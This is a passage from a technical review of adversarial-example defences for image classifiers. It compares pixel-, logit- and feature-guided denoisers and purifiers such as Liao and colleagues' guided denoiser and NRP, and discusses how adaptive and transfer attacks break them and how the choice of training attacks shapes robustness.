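The discarded autoencoder was also trained on a pixel-wise loss, but was much worse than the U-net at minimising it. On the 4/255 attacks from the training networks, the attacked images had an average pixel error of 0.0177, on the scale that Liao and colleagues use. The U-net reduced this to 0.0140. The autoencoder lost so much detail that its "cleaned" images were further from the originals than the attacked ones were, with an error of 0.0359. Yet Inception v3 classified 51.4% of the autoencoder's images correctly, and only 20.0% of the U-net's. At 16/255 the autoencoder again had more than twice the U-net's pixel error but higher accuracy, 36.7% against 13.8%.

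To find out why, Liao and colleagues followed the images through Inception v3 layer by layer. For a processed image x̂ and its original x, they computed

E = ‖h(x̂) − h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

at each layer, where h stands for that layer's activations. An E of 0.1 means that the activations have changed by a tenth of their overall size. They averaged the results over 30 adversarial images made with the four-step attack at 16/255, and used images with Gaussian noise as a comparison.

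The pixel-guided denoiser removed much of the perturbation from the pixels, but the remainder grew from layer to layer, which Liao and colleagues call error amplification. By the top layer, it was far above the level for Gaussian noise and close to the level for images that had not been denoised. Images from the logit-guided denoiser started with more pixel error than the attacked images but finished near the level for Gaussian noise.

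Thirty images is a small sample, but other researchers have seen the same growth elsewhere. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, measured it in a VGG-16 network whose activations they had rounded to a few bits. Their explanation uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant for a whole network is at most the product of the constants for its layers:

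Lip(network) ≤ Lip(layer 1) × Lip(layer 2) × … × Lip(layer L).

If each of a network's 16 layers can enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.2, the whole network can enlarge it by a factor of up to about 18. Most small differences grow far less than this, but an attacker searches for the ones that grow most.

Lin and colleagues also tested the explanation by adding a penalty during training that keeps each layer's constant close to 1. With ordinary, unrounded activations, the penalty raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 49.1%, and its accuracy on clean images by about a point. This suggests that amplification causes some of the misclassification, although the penalty may also have changed the network in other ways.

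Comparing amplification between networks is harder. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows a network's internal activations, where an attack visibly raises activity in areas with no relevant content, but it cautions that noise levels in different architectures are difficult to compare. The measurements on Inception v3 avoid this problem because every image went through the same network.

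### A linear example

Even a single linear layer can respond very differently to two errors of equal size. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 input values. Suppose a classifier computes one logit as a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01, and a denoiser has left an error of exactly 1/255 in each value, positive in some and negative in others.

In the worst case, the sign of each error matches the sign of its weight. Every input then pushes the logit up, and the total shift is

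150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the signs are random instead, most of the pushes cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015.

The first shift is almost 400 times the second. If the other logits stay fixed, a shift of 5.9 multiplies the odds of this class against any other by about 366, while a shift of 0.015 changes them by less than 2%. A pixel-wise loss, whether it uses absolute or squared differences, gives both images the same score because it doesn't depend on the weights.

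| Error left in each input | Signs | Average pixel error | Typical shift in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | match the weights | 1/255 | 5.9 |
| 1/255 | random | 1/255 | 0.015 |
| 16/255 | random | 16/255 | 0.24 |

The last row has 16 times as much pixel error as the first but moves the logit about a twenty-fourth as far. Training a denoiser on pixels would therefore favour the first row's image, while training it on this logit would favour the last row's.

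The example extends Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that random noise with an average of zero has an expected effect of zero on any fixed weighted sum. In their experiment, a digit classifier trained on images with random noise of ±ε in every pixel still misread 86.2% of gradient-sign adversarial examples, compared with 17.9% after training on adversarial examples with the same ε.

A deep network is not a weighted sum, so the figures in the table don't predict anything about Inception v3. The gap between the two kinds of error is likely to widen across layers, since each layer can amplify a difference that the previous layer has already enlarged.

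### Half a perturbation is still an attack

Liao and colleagues compared the perturbation that the attacker added to each pixel with the perturbation that the pixel guided denoiser predicted, and fitted a straight line to the results. Perfect denoising would give a slope of 1. The slope was roughly one half, so on average the denoiser removed about half of each perturbation and left the other half, with its signs intact, as a weaker version of the same attack.

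Halving the perturbation in an attack on the training networks does very little to weaken it. Undefended Inception v3 scored 14.5% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 16/255, so a perturbation a quarter of the size did about as much damage. Attacks from Inception v4 fit Inception v3's weaknesses less exactly, and their strength does depend on size. Against them, undefended Inception v3 scored 61.2% at 4/255 and 41.0% at 16/255. This difference probably explains much of why the pixel guided denoiser helped against Inception v4's attacks and failed against the others.

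The low slope may come from the loss itself. Suppose that, given the input image, the perturbation at some pixel has a 60% chance of being positive, and its size is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 16. The estimate that minimises the expected absolute error is the median of this distribution, which is +3, although the average size is 8.5. When the sign is uncertain, the denoiser therefore minimises this loss by correcting too little.

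Liao and colleagues report a crude remedy in the supplement. They doubled every correction the trained pixel guided denoiser made, without retraining it.

| Denoiser | Clean images | Training networks, 4/255 | Training networks, 16/255 | Inception v4, 4/255 | Inception v4, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Pixel, corrections doubled | 73.7% | 40.7% | 50.8% | 70.9% | 67.4% |
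| Logit | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |

At 16/255, doubling the denoiser's corrections closed about two thirds of the gap to the logit-guided denoiser on attacks made with the training networks, and slightly more on attacks made with Inception v4. At 4/255 it closed less than half. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 points. The 13.8% figure therefore exaggerates the weakness of pixel-wise training, since much of the deficit came from corrections that were too small rather than corrections to the wrong pixels. Even with doubling, the pixel-trained denoiser did worse than the logit-guided one in every test.

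### Noisier images that classify better

The logit-guided denoiser's line had a slope above 1, and its predictions scattered widely around the line. It overcorrected on average and added new noise, so its images had more pixel error than the attacked images. In magnified crops of one photograph, the pixel-guided denoiser's output looks closer to the original than the logit-guided denoiser's.

Liao and colleagues conclude that the guided denoiser protects the classifier both by removing adversarial noise, since its corrections correlate strongly with the attacker's changes, and by adding a perturbation that pushes the classifier towards the right answer. They call it an "anti-adversarial transformer" for this reason. In the linear example, such a denoiser could leave an error of 1/255 in every input without moving the logit, provided that half of the errors push it up and half push it down.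 The logit loss would then be zero, but a pixel-wise loss would be the same as if all the errors pushed the logit in one direction.

The drawback is that the helpful perturbation depends on one classifier's weights. With different weights, errors that used to cancel may add up. But harmful perturbations transfer between classifiers because the classifiers have learned similar things, and helpful ones might transfer for the same reason. Liao and colleagues expected them to.

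### Moving the denoiser to a ResNet

The logit-guided denoiser trained with Inception v3 protected a ResNet almost as well as a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. On attacks from the training networks at 16/255, the ResNet scored 38.4% alone, 71.7% with the Inception-trained denoiser, and 72.9% with the ResNet-trained one. The gap between the two denoisers was similarly small on attacks from Inception v4.

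Half of the attacks from the training networks are one-step attacks on Inception v3 alone. For the ResNet these are ordinary transferred attacks, and it scored 51.4% on them without any defence. The four-step attacks on all three networks, one of which is a relative of this ResNet, reduced its undefended score to 25.3%. The borrowed denoiser raised that to 67.1%, compared with 68.1% for the specially trained one, so the good average does not depend on the easier one-step attacks.

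The same denoiser also generalised to new kinds of objects. When Liao and colleagues trained it on 750 of ImageNet's classes and tested it on the other 250, accuracy on the attacks from Inception v4 at 16/255 rose from 41.7% to 72.2%.

The supplement contains a less encouraging result. Liao and colleagues trained a second logit-guided denoiser with an adversarially trained Inception v3, then tested combinations of the two denoisers and two classifiers. When each classifier sat behind its own denoiser and the logits were averaged, accuracy on the training networks' attacks at 4/255 was 77.4%. When each denoiser fed both classifiers, accuracy fell to 69.9%. The first denoiser probably didn't cause the drop, because it scored 75.6% when it fed both classifiers by itself. The more likely cause is the pairing of the second denoiser with the ordinary Inception v3. Small perturbations left after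 denoising may affect an ordinary classifier but not an adversarially trained one, in which case guidance from the latter would not teach the denoiser to remove them. Liao and colleagues do not report that pairing separately, so this remains a guess.

They also did not put the pixel guided denoiser in front of the ResNet, so their experiment shows that a denoiser trained with a guided loss can transfer well, but not whether one trained with a pixel-wise loss would transfer better or worse. Comparing a denoiser trained on pixels alone with a "specially trained" version hardly makes sense, because no classifier appears in its loss and a version trained for the ResNet on the same images would be the same network. The two would perform equally even if they protected the ResNet badly. A defender cares about the new classifier's accuracy, and the closest available evidence is Inception v3's accuracy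 of 55.7% against attacks from Inception v4, or 67.4% with the corrections doubled.

### Attacking the denoiser and the classifier together

Liao and colleagues entered a feature-guided version of their defence in a 2017 competition organised by Google Brain and won first place among 107 teams. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, report that it scored 95.3% on average over the submitted attacks. The entry averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each behind its own denoiser, and two of the four were adversarially trained, so the score can't be credited to the denoisers alone. Its worst score was only 11.8%, against attackers who could neither inspect nor query it, while the entry in 24th place never fell below 53.6%.

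With access to the defence, an attack becomes simple. An adaptive attacker only needs the gradient of the full model, which by the chain rule is

∇ₓ L(T(P(x)), y) = Jᵀ · ∇ᵤ L(T(u), y), with u = P(x).

The matrix J records how each pixel of the cleaned image responds to each pixel of the input. Multiplying by its transpose converts a change to the cleaned image that would hurt T into a change to the input that produces it after cleaning. The U-net is differentiable and contains no randomness, so standard software computes the whole expression automatically. Athalye and Carlini needed only ordinary projected gradient descent on this gradient to reduce accuracy to 0% at 4/255. They could also make the defended classifier output any label they chose, with a success rate of 100%. For another defence in the same note, which replaces random pixels with their neighbours, they had to approximate a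 step that has no useful gradient.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues had already broken the denoiser independently, with half that budget, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). At 2/255, their copy of the defence was 75% accurate under an attack transferred from the undefended classifier, but 0% accurate under an attack on the full model. They call such a defence obscure, meaning that the adversarial examples still exist but the usual test does not find them.

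Gu and Rigazio had found the same problem in 2014. When they attacked their autoencoder and a digit classifier as one network, they needed smaller perturbations than for the classifier alone. For the convolutional network, the average distortion dropped from 0.095 to 0.038. They suggested that the autoencoder had extra blind spots because its training did not involve the classification task. That may be part of the reason, but the logit-guided denoiser was trained with guidance from a classifier and still failed completely. Such guidance evidently does not protect against an adaptive attack when the training images come only from oblivious attacks.

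The comparison between losses still holds for oblivious attacks. The logit-guided denoiser removed those perturbations more effectively than the pixel version, and error amplification remains a good explanation. Neither team attacked the pixel version through the full model, but comparing the two that way would tell us little, because the guided version's accuracy had already fallen to zero under that kind of attack.

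There is more disagreement about how well the denoiser protects against an attacker who cannot see it. Uesato and colleagues credit it with real progress in that setting. Athalye and Carlini are more sceptical, because in their experience defences that fail against an attacker with full access tend to fail against one without it too. Liao and colleagues' own supplement had already given a reason for doubt. The logit-guided denoiser led the adversarially trained Inception v3 by 20 points against a one-step attack on five other networks at 16/255, but against the eight-step version the two scored practically the same, at 59.4% and 59.3%.

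Stronger transfer attacks later fooled the defended system most of the time at large perturbation budgets. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) attacked four ordinary classifiers together at 16/255 and tested the resulting images on the denoiser, which several of them had helped to build. A one-step attack fooled the defended system 4.9% of the time. A stronger attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step reached 57.7%, and smoothing its gradients with a 15-by-15 filter raised that to 82.6%. Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothed perturbations depending less on exact position, which helps because defended and undefended classifiers rely on different image regions. The denoiser had also been trained only on unsmoothed perturbations, which may have made smooth ones harder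 for it to recognise. The attacks in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) had average success rates above 90% on nine defences, including this one.

Newer purifiers are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found in 2026 that a simple attack computed through a stand-in purifier beats several attacks designed specifically for diffusion-based purifiers.

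Before training began, Liao and colleagues made all 210,000 training images by attacking classifiers with no denoiser in front of them. The U-net was therefore never trained on perturbations designed to withstand its own denoising. The researchers acknowledged that its ability depends on how well the training attacks represent the real ones, and proposed generating new attacks while the denoiser trains.

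## Which attack supplies the training examples

P learns to remove only the kinds of perturbation in its training images, so how well the defence transfers depends partly on how the defender makes those perturbations. The defender has to choose which model to attack, what the attack should maximise, and whether the attack should pass through P.

### The same purifier, trained on different attacks

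Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, tested the effect of the training attack fairly directly. Their purifier moves an attacked image towards its original in small steps, and its loss involves no classifier. They trained one version on projected gradient descent and another on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest L2 change that causes a mistake. They trained a third on images with Gaussian noise instead of attacks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a Wide ResNet behind each version under oblivious attacks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

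| Purifier trained on | CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent | CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | CIFAR-100, projected gradient descent | CIFAR-100, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Projected gradient descent | 92.23 | 91.45 | 52.90 | 66.67 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 87.33 | 94.36 | 28.67 | 75.51 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.81 | 89.44 | 59.57 | 60.65 |

On CIFAR-100, the purifier trained on Carlini–Wagner examples does 47 points worse when the attacker switches to projected gradient descent. The purifier trained on projected gradient descent shows no similar drop when the attacker switches to Carlini–Wagner. Collaert and colleagues suggest that projected gradient descent makes larger and more widely spread perturbations, so a purifier trained to remove them generalises better.

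Training on noise gives the most even results, but it lowers CIFAR-100 accuracy on clean images from 80.73% to 60.75%, while training on attacks does not reduce it. The noise-trained version also has a different architecture and adds randomness while cleaning, so the comparison isn't exact. Under a strong adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy falls to about 1% for the two attack-trained versions and to 43% for the noise-trained one.

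The training examples also affect what P does to images that nobody has attacked. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, argue that P learns a direction, from the attacked image x′ = x + δ to the original x. If P treats two nearly identical images alike, then

P(x) − x ≈ P(x′) − x′ ≈ −δ,

and P subtracts from a clean image a perturbation that was never there. To estimate the damage, they subtracted such perturbations from CIFAR-10 images and gave the results to an ordinary ResNet-18. It classified 89.94% correctly, compared with 95.16% for the originals.

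That test did not include a purifier, and a real one can learn to tell the two cases apart. Collaert and colleagues drew the perturbation budget at random from zero upwards, so some training images were almost clean. That probably explains why their attack-trained purifiers did not reduce clean accuracy. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) also recommends random budgets for adversarial training, because classifiers trained with a single value of ε became robust only to that value.

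### Attacking one classifier or several

Attacks with many steps tend to overfit to their source classifier. Kurakin and colleagues found this even between two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starts. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, 56% of the one-step examples that fooled the first copy also fooled the second. The figure was 46% for an iterative attack on the true label, and only 13% for an iterative attack that pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

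A defender who runs a long attack on a single classifier may therefore fill the training set with perturbations that matter mainly to that classifier. One-step examples transfer better but teach less. An Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step examples classified 73.9% of one-step attacked images correctly at 16/255, and 1.5% of images from the iterative version of the same attack. (This was a classifier rather than a denoiser, but a denoiser could fall into the same trap.)

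One way around the dilemma is to attack several classifiers at once. The attack can take many steps, and each step has to work against the whole group rather than a single classifier. Liao and colleagues did this for part of their training set. However, this approach requires several suitable classifiers, and the perturbations still come from pushing predictions away from class labels.

### Label leakage

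The one-step gradient-sign attack has the true label y in its formula, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on y. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on such images, it classified test images more accurately after an attack at 8/255 (88.7%) than before it (76.6%).

They call this label leaking, and later papers call it label leakage. They attribute it to the simple, predictable transformation made by a single gradient step, which a network can learn to recognise and use as a clue to the correct label. They count a label as leaked if the model classifies an image correctly after an attack that uses the true label, but wrongly after one that doesn't. They then repeated the training and testing with a one-step attack towards the least likely class, which doesn't need the true label. Accuracy was then higher on clean images (77.3%) than on attacked ones (73.4%), as one would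 expect. The effect also vanished with iterative attacks, presumably because their output is more varied.

Leakage could mislead someone training a pre-processing model with a label loss. P might learn to turn the pattern that reveals the label into a signal T can use, instead of removing it. It would then score very well on the training attack and poorly on others. For this reason, *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) trains its denoising autoencoder on one-step attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class.

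Leaving out the true label may not prevent leakage. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports leakage even then and attributes it to one-step training itself. After such training, a small step in the direction of the attack can lower the network's loss instead of raising it. This would also explain why Kurakin and colleagues found no leakage with iterative attacks.

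An attack on internal features avoids label leaking because it doesn't use the true label, so P can't recover the label from the perturbation. Several purifier papers give this as a reason for using such an attack, but it is a weaker reason than they suggest. The obvious alternative, projected gradient descent, is iterative and shouldn't leak labels much anyway. Transfer between models is a better reason to attack internal features.

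### Disturbing the features of a fixed VGG network

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, trained a purifier that they call NRP, for Neural Representation Purifier, on perturbations that push an image's internal representation as far as possible from where it started. The representation comes from VGG-16, an older convolutional network, which they trained on ImageNet and then froze. Let h(x) stand for the activations in the third convolutional layer of its third block. The attack, which they call self-supervised perturbation, looks for

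max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

It works as follows:

1. Add random noise to x to get a starting point x′.
2. Run both images through VGG-16 and measure the distance between their activations.
3. Change x′ by one step of projected gradient descent, with this distance in place of the classification loss.
4. Repeat from step 2, up to 100 times.

The noise is necessary because the distance between an image and itself is zero. This is the minimum distance, so the gradient there gives no direction to move in.

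The next table gives the accuracy (%) of five other classifiers on adversarial examples made with VGG-16 at 16/255. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

| Attack on VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ResNet-152 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 95.1 | 97.8 |
| Ten gradient-sign steps | 69.2 | 79.0 | 85.6 | 83.5 | 92.1 |
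| The same with momentum | 20.4 | 25.2 | 26.8 | 43.0 | 62.0 |
| Momentum plus random resizing | 14.7 | 21.0 | 21.5 | 35.8 | 53.7 |
| Self-supervised perturbation | 5.3 | 16.5 | 14.1 | 25.9 | 58.0 |

The feature attack transfers best to four of the five. It takes up to ten times as many steps as the others, but that doesn't seem to explain its lead, because Naseer and colleagues found that the two momentum attacks level off within ten steps and the plain iterative attack gets worse with more steps. The feature attack's perturbations also transfer to other tasks. The average precision of RetinaNet, an object detector, fell from 53.78 to 5.16, and the accuracy of SegNet, which assigns a class to every pixel, fell from 79.70% to 32.59%. The perturbations would be unlikely to have these effects if they depended on ImageNet's class labels.

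Adversarial examples made from VGG's middle layer transferred best. Naseer and colleagues think this is because the early layers capture only low-level detail and the late ones become too specific to the labels. VGG features also produced more transferable examples than ordinary ResNet-50 features did. Adversarial training improved the ResNet-50's features as a source, which fits the evidence that robust models are often good sources of attacks.

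An attack that uses no labels does not necessarily transfer well. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) had already proposed a label-free training attack, which perturbs a batch of images together, taking into account the relationships between them. When Naseer and colleagues tested its transfer, Inception v3's accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 5.3% under their own attack.

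The same team tested whether training on examples from the better attack produces a better purifier. They retrained their network, NRP, once on images with Gaussian noise and once on one-step adversarial examples. Neither version protected an adversarially trained classifier against a strong transferred attack as well as the original did, although the one-step version did better than the noise version. This comparison is more relevant to defence transfer than the attack figures are, because only the perturbations in the training images were meant to change. The original NRP needed only 25,000 unlabelled photographs for training.

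### Disturbing the features behind a prediction

In *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2021), the attack concentrates on the features that contribute most to the classifier's prediction. It takes each channel f_k of the last convolutional layer and multiplies it by w_k, the weight that the classifier gives this channel for the class it predicts. The weighted channels are the class activation features:

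Φ(x) = (w₁f₁(x), …, w_K f_K(x)).

The attack then maximises ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ within the budget, using the same loop of gradient steps and clipping. As printed, the algorithm starts from x, where this distance is zero, so a working version presumably adds a little noise first. The attack doesn't need the true label, but it uses a predicted class and a late layer, a kind of layer that Naseer and colleagues considered too specific to the labels.

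Even so, the resulting denoiser transferred well against oblivious attacks. Zhou, Gao and colleagues trained it with a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and then used it with two other networks. With the denoiser, the error rate under projected gradient descent was 12.79% for the VGG-19, 18.86% for a ResNet-50 and 20.18% for a Wide ResNet. Without it, the ResNet-50 and the Wide ResNet misclassified every attacked image.

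Zhou, Gao and colleagues' comparison with Liao and colleagues' older denoiser is harder to interpret. Under projected gradient descent, the VGG-19 had an error rate of 46.87% behind the older denoiser, more than three times its rate behind the newer one. But Zhou, Gao and colleagues had retrained the older denoiser on Carlini–Wagner examples, which Collaert and colleagues later found to be poor preparation for projected gradient descent. Under another attack that, like Carlini–Wagner, searches for small L2 changes, the error rates were nearly the same, at 9.18% with the older denoiser and 9.24% with the newer. Much of the newer denoiser's advantage may therefore come from its training examples rather than the rest of the method.

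The perturbation budget used in training also mattered. The denoiser learned from perturbations of 8/255 and held up reasonably well to about 12/255, but its protection declined sharply beyond that. An adaptive attack computed through both the denoiser and the VGG-19 raised the error rate to 95.18%. Like Liao and colleagues' denoiser, this one had been trained only on attacks computed without it.

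### When adding P makes a classifier easier to attack

An adaptive attack usually reduces an ordinary classifier's accuracy to nearly zero with or without a denoiser, so comparing the two cases can't show whether the denoiser does any harm. Zhou and colleagues, in their paper on joint adversarial training, used adversarially trained classifiers instead. They found that putting a denoiser in front of these classifiers often lowered their accuracy under white-box adaptive attack, and called this the robustness degradation effect.

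The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. TRADES, MMA and MART are variants of adversarial training. APE-G is a denoiser trained against a network that learns to distinguish cleaned images from natural ones, and HGD is Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser. The denoisers were trained using the TRADES classifier.

| Denoiser | TRADES, under AutoAttack | Standard, under projected gradient descent | MMA, under projected gradient descent | MART, under projected gradient descent |
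|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.10 | 43.29 | 43.56 | 48.54 |
| APE-G | 16.35 | 27.35 | 29.02 | 34.34 |
| HGD | 17.36 | 7.86 | 9.09 | 10.97 |
| NRP | 18.51 | 13.71 | 16.56 | 21.32 |

Poor defence transfer can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy fell by more than 25 points even for the TRADES classifier. NRP's highly transferable training perturbations did not prevent the damage either, because the attack that makes them runs through VGG-16 and does not take the purifier into account. Tests on clean images alone would not reveal the damage, since the standard classifier scored 82.38% on its own and between 82.43% and 82.64% behind the three denoisers.

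A robust classifier resists changes only up to a certain size in the image it receives. P can turn a small change in its input into a larger change in its output, and an adaptive attacker can search for the inputs that P amplifies most. Zhou and colleagues measured this with an adaptive attack. The attacked images had an average L1 distance from the originals of 7.51 before pre-processing and 18.68 after it. These are probably average changes per pixel value in steps out of 255, since 7.51 is just under the attack's limit of 8. If so, the classifier was receiving changes more than twice as large as those it had learned to resist.

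### Making new examples while P trains

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the problem was partly due to training on oblivious examples, which stay fixed throughout training because T is frozen. They proposed using full adversarial examples instead, made by attacking the full model. The attacker's best perturbation changes each time P's weights change, so the trainer has to keep making new examples.

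To test this, they retrained APE-G and HGD on full adversarial examples. They kept each method's original loss and used the same kind of attack, projected gradient descent, so the main difference was whether the attack went through P. They then placed the denoisers in front of two adversarially trained classifiers and attacked the full models. The classifiers were clearly more accurate with the retrained denoisers than with the originals, but still less accurate than with no denoiser.

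This is good evidence that the source of the examples matters, since a change of loss can't explain the gain. But it covers only two denoisers and one set of small images, and it measures white-box robustness rather than defence transfer. Examples made through P and one T could even make P more dependent on that T.

Zhou and colleagues' own method tries to reduce that risk by moving the attack into feature space:

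x* = argmax d(f(x′), f(x)) over all ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where f gives the activations inside the full model, after the image has passed through P and part of T. They take f from the third block of a ResNet-18, for much the same reason that Naseer and colleagues chose a middle layer. No true label enters the attack, and the examples follow P as it changes. They cite Zhang and Wang for the benefit of training on transferable attacks, although Naseer and colleagues had found that Zhang and Wang's own attack transfers poorly. The examples also still depend on a single classifier. And the method costs more, because a defender can prepare oblivious examples once and reuse them, while full adversarial examples require an attack through two networks at every training step.

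### Restoring pixels to build a better attack

Attackers also train networks to restore pixels. In *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022) consider an attacker who has no trained classifier, no labels and at most 20 images. This attacker needs a surrogate that can learn something useful from so few images. An earlier method by Li, Guo and Chen trains an autoencoder to restore images that have been rotated or had their pieces shuffled. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that spoils the restoration and sends the perturbed image to the target model.

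Malik and colleagues add adversarial training to the autoencoder. Let R stand for the rotation or shuffling and A for the autoencoder. At every training step, they first make a one-step perturbation of at most 2/255 that increases the restoration error

‖A(R(x′)) − x‖².

They then update the autoencoder to restore both the perturbed image and the clean one, and add a term that keeps its internal features for the two images similar. They argue that this stops the autoencoder from memorising its few images and gives it features that other networks are more likely to share.

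The surrogates were tested by attacking 5,000 ImageNet images with a large budget of 0.1, or about 25/255. The table shows the average accuracy of the target models, so lower is better for the attacker. The last row is a version that also uses labels, training the autoencoder to turn each image into a chosen example of its class.

| Surrogate's task | Seven convolutional networks: baseline | With adversarial training | Four vision transformers: baseline | With adversarial training |
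|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 43.27% | 26.87% | 51.57% | 41.08% |
| Jigsaw | 43.71% | 24.81% | 51.61% | 43.37% |
| Class examples (uses labels) | 29.29% | 22.84% | 41.23% | 36.94% |

The gain is large for an attacker with so little data, and the improved attack also got past NRP more often than the baseline did. Making the surrogate more robust did not always strengthen the attack. When Malik and colleagues raised the training budget from 2/255 to 8/255, the convolutional networks' accuracy under the rotation attack rose from 26.87% to 34.01%, so the attack had become weaker.

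The rotation and jigsaw baselines also restore pixels, so the gain in transfer comes from the adversarial training and the feature term, and it doesn't support using pixel-wise losses in defences. Removing the feature term raised accuracy under the rotation attack from 26.87% to 29.62%, so matching features as well as pixels made the attack stronger. Malik and colleagues measured attack transfer, and their autoencoder never cleans an image for a classifier. Features that help it fool unfamiliar networks need not make it good at protecting them. Testing the defensive claim would take two purifiers trained on the same attacks, one with a pixel-wise loss and one without, each in front of classifiers that it had not trained with.

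## Purifiers that mix pixel, feature and realism losses

Naseer and colleagues ran a similar test on NRP. They trained the purifier with and without a pixel-wise loss, then tested both versions with a classifier that was not used in training. The version trained without the pixel-wise loss did slightly worse. That result is hard to interpret without knowing the rest of NRP's training loss, which has two other terms.

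### NRP's three losses

Naseer and colleagues train NRP to minimise

L = 1 · L_feature + 0.01 · L_pixel + 0.005 · L_realism.

The feature loss is the average absolute difference between the VGG-16 activations for the cleaned image and those for the original. NRP also uses this frozen network to generate its training attacks. VGG-16 takes the place of the target model, so NRP can train without any of the classifiers it will later protect.

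The pixel-wise loss uses the L2 distance. Naseer and colleagues included it for smoothing, not for transfer. Adversarial perturbations resemble noise, so smoothing an image can weaken them. The loss encourages smooth output because, when a pixel's value is uncertain, a network minimises the loss by predicting roughly the average of the possible values, and averaging several plausible textures produces a blur.

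The realism loss puts fine texture back. A second network, the critic C, learns to give original photographs higher scores than cleaned ones, while P learns to close the gap by minimising

L_realism = −log σ(C(P(x′)) − C(x)).

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is 0.69 when the critic scores both images equally, and 3.05 when the cleaned image scores 3 points lower. Most papers call this an adversarial loss because P and the critic train against each other, but it is not directly related to adversarial examples.

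### Why the weights are a poor guide

How much each loss matters depends on its scale as well as its weight, and the three losses have very different scales. The feature loss therefore doesn't necessarily matter a hundred times as much as the pixel-wise loss, even though their weights are 1 and 0.01.

NRP trains on crops of 128 by 128 pixels, which hold 49,152 colour values. If values run from 0 to 1 and a cleaned crop is wrong by 1/255 everywhere, the L2 distance is √49,152 / 255 ≈ 0.87. Multiplied by its weight of 0.01, the pixel term is about 0.009. Many programs instead compute the average squared error, which is about 0.000015 for the same crop. With the same weight, the pixel term would then be more than 50,000 times smaller. The size of the feature loss depends on how large VGG-16's activations are.

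*Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* trains an autoencoder to minimise a pixel-wise loss, with a weight of 0.0013, plus squared differences in three VGG-16 feature maps, with weights of 0.00048, 0.00024 and 0.00012. Each weight is one divided by the number of values in its term. The pixel weight is the largest because the image has only 784 values, while the feature maps have between 2,048 and 8,192. If the program sums the squared differences, the weights turn each sum into an average and favour none of the terms.

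Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features*, keep the weight of their pixel-wise loss at 1 for both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but multiply the weights of all their other losses by 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Pixels are unlikely to matter a thousand times less in colour photographs, so the practical way to find out how much a loss contributes is an ablation, which means removing the loss, retraining the network and testing it again.

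### From classification to detection and segmentation

Naseer and colleagues tested NRP in front of an Inception-ResNet v2 that other researchers had adversarially trained. The attackers used four ordinary classifiers as sources and ignored the purifier. (Naseer and colleagues also tried an attacker who trains an imitation of NRP.) The next table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded at 16/255 when the attackers used all four classifiers together. It includes Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser and the older purifier from *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017), which uses a pixel-wise and a realism loss but no feature loss.

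| Attack on four classifiers | Guided denoiser | APE-GAN | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step | 4.9 | 32.0 | 3.7 |
| One step, smoothed gradient | 29.9 | 42.1 | 7.9 |
| Momentum | 38.6 | 44.6 | 10.1 |
| Momentum, smoothed gradient | 73.3 | 69.3 | 27.8 |
| Momentum and random resizing | 57.7 | 59.6 | 11.4 |
| Momentum, resizing and smoothed gradient | 82.6 | 74.5 | 31.9 |

The strongest attack succeeded 31.9% of the time against NRP, compared with 82.6% against the guided denoiser. This is the paper's main comparison, although APE-GAN was the better of the older defences against this attack.

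The gap between 82.6% and 31.9% also overstates how much NRP protects an otherwise undefended classifier. When a ResNet-152 was the only source model, the same attack fooled the Inception-ResNet 47.7% of the time with no purifier, 17.8% with NRP and 51.8% with the older guided denoiser. The guided denoiser therefore gave no visible benefit in this case.

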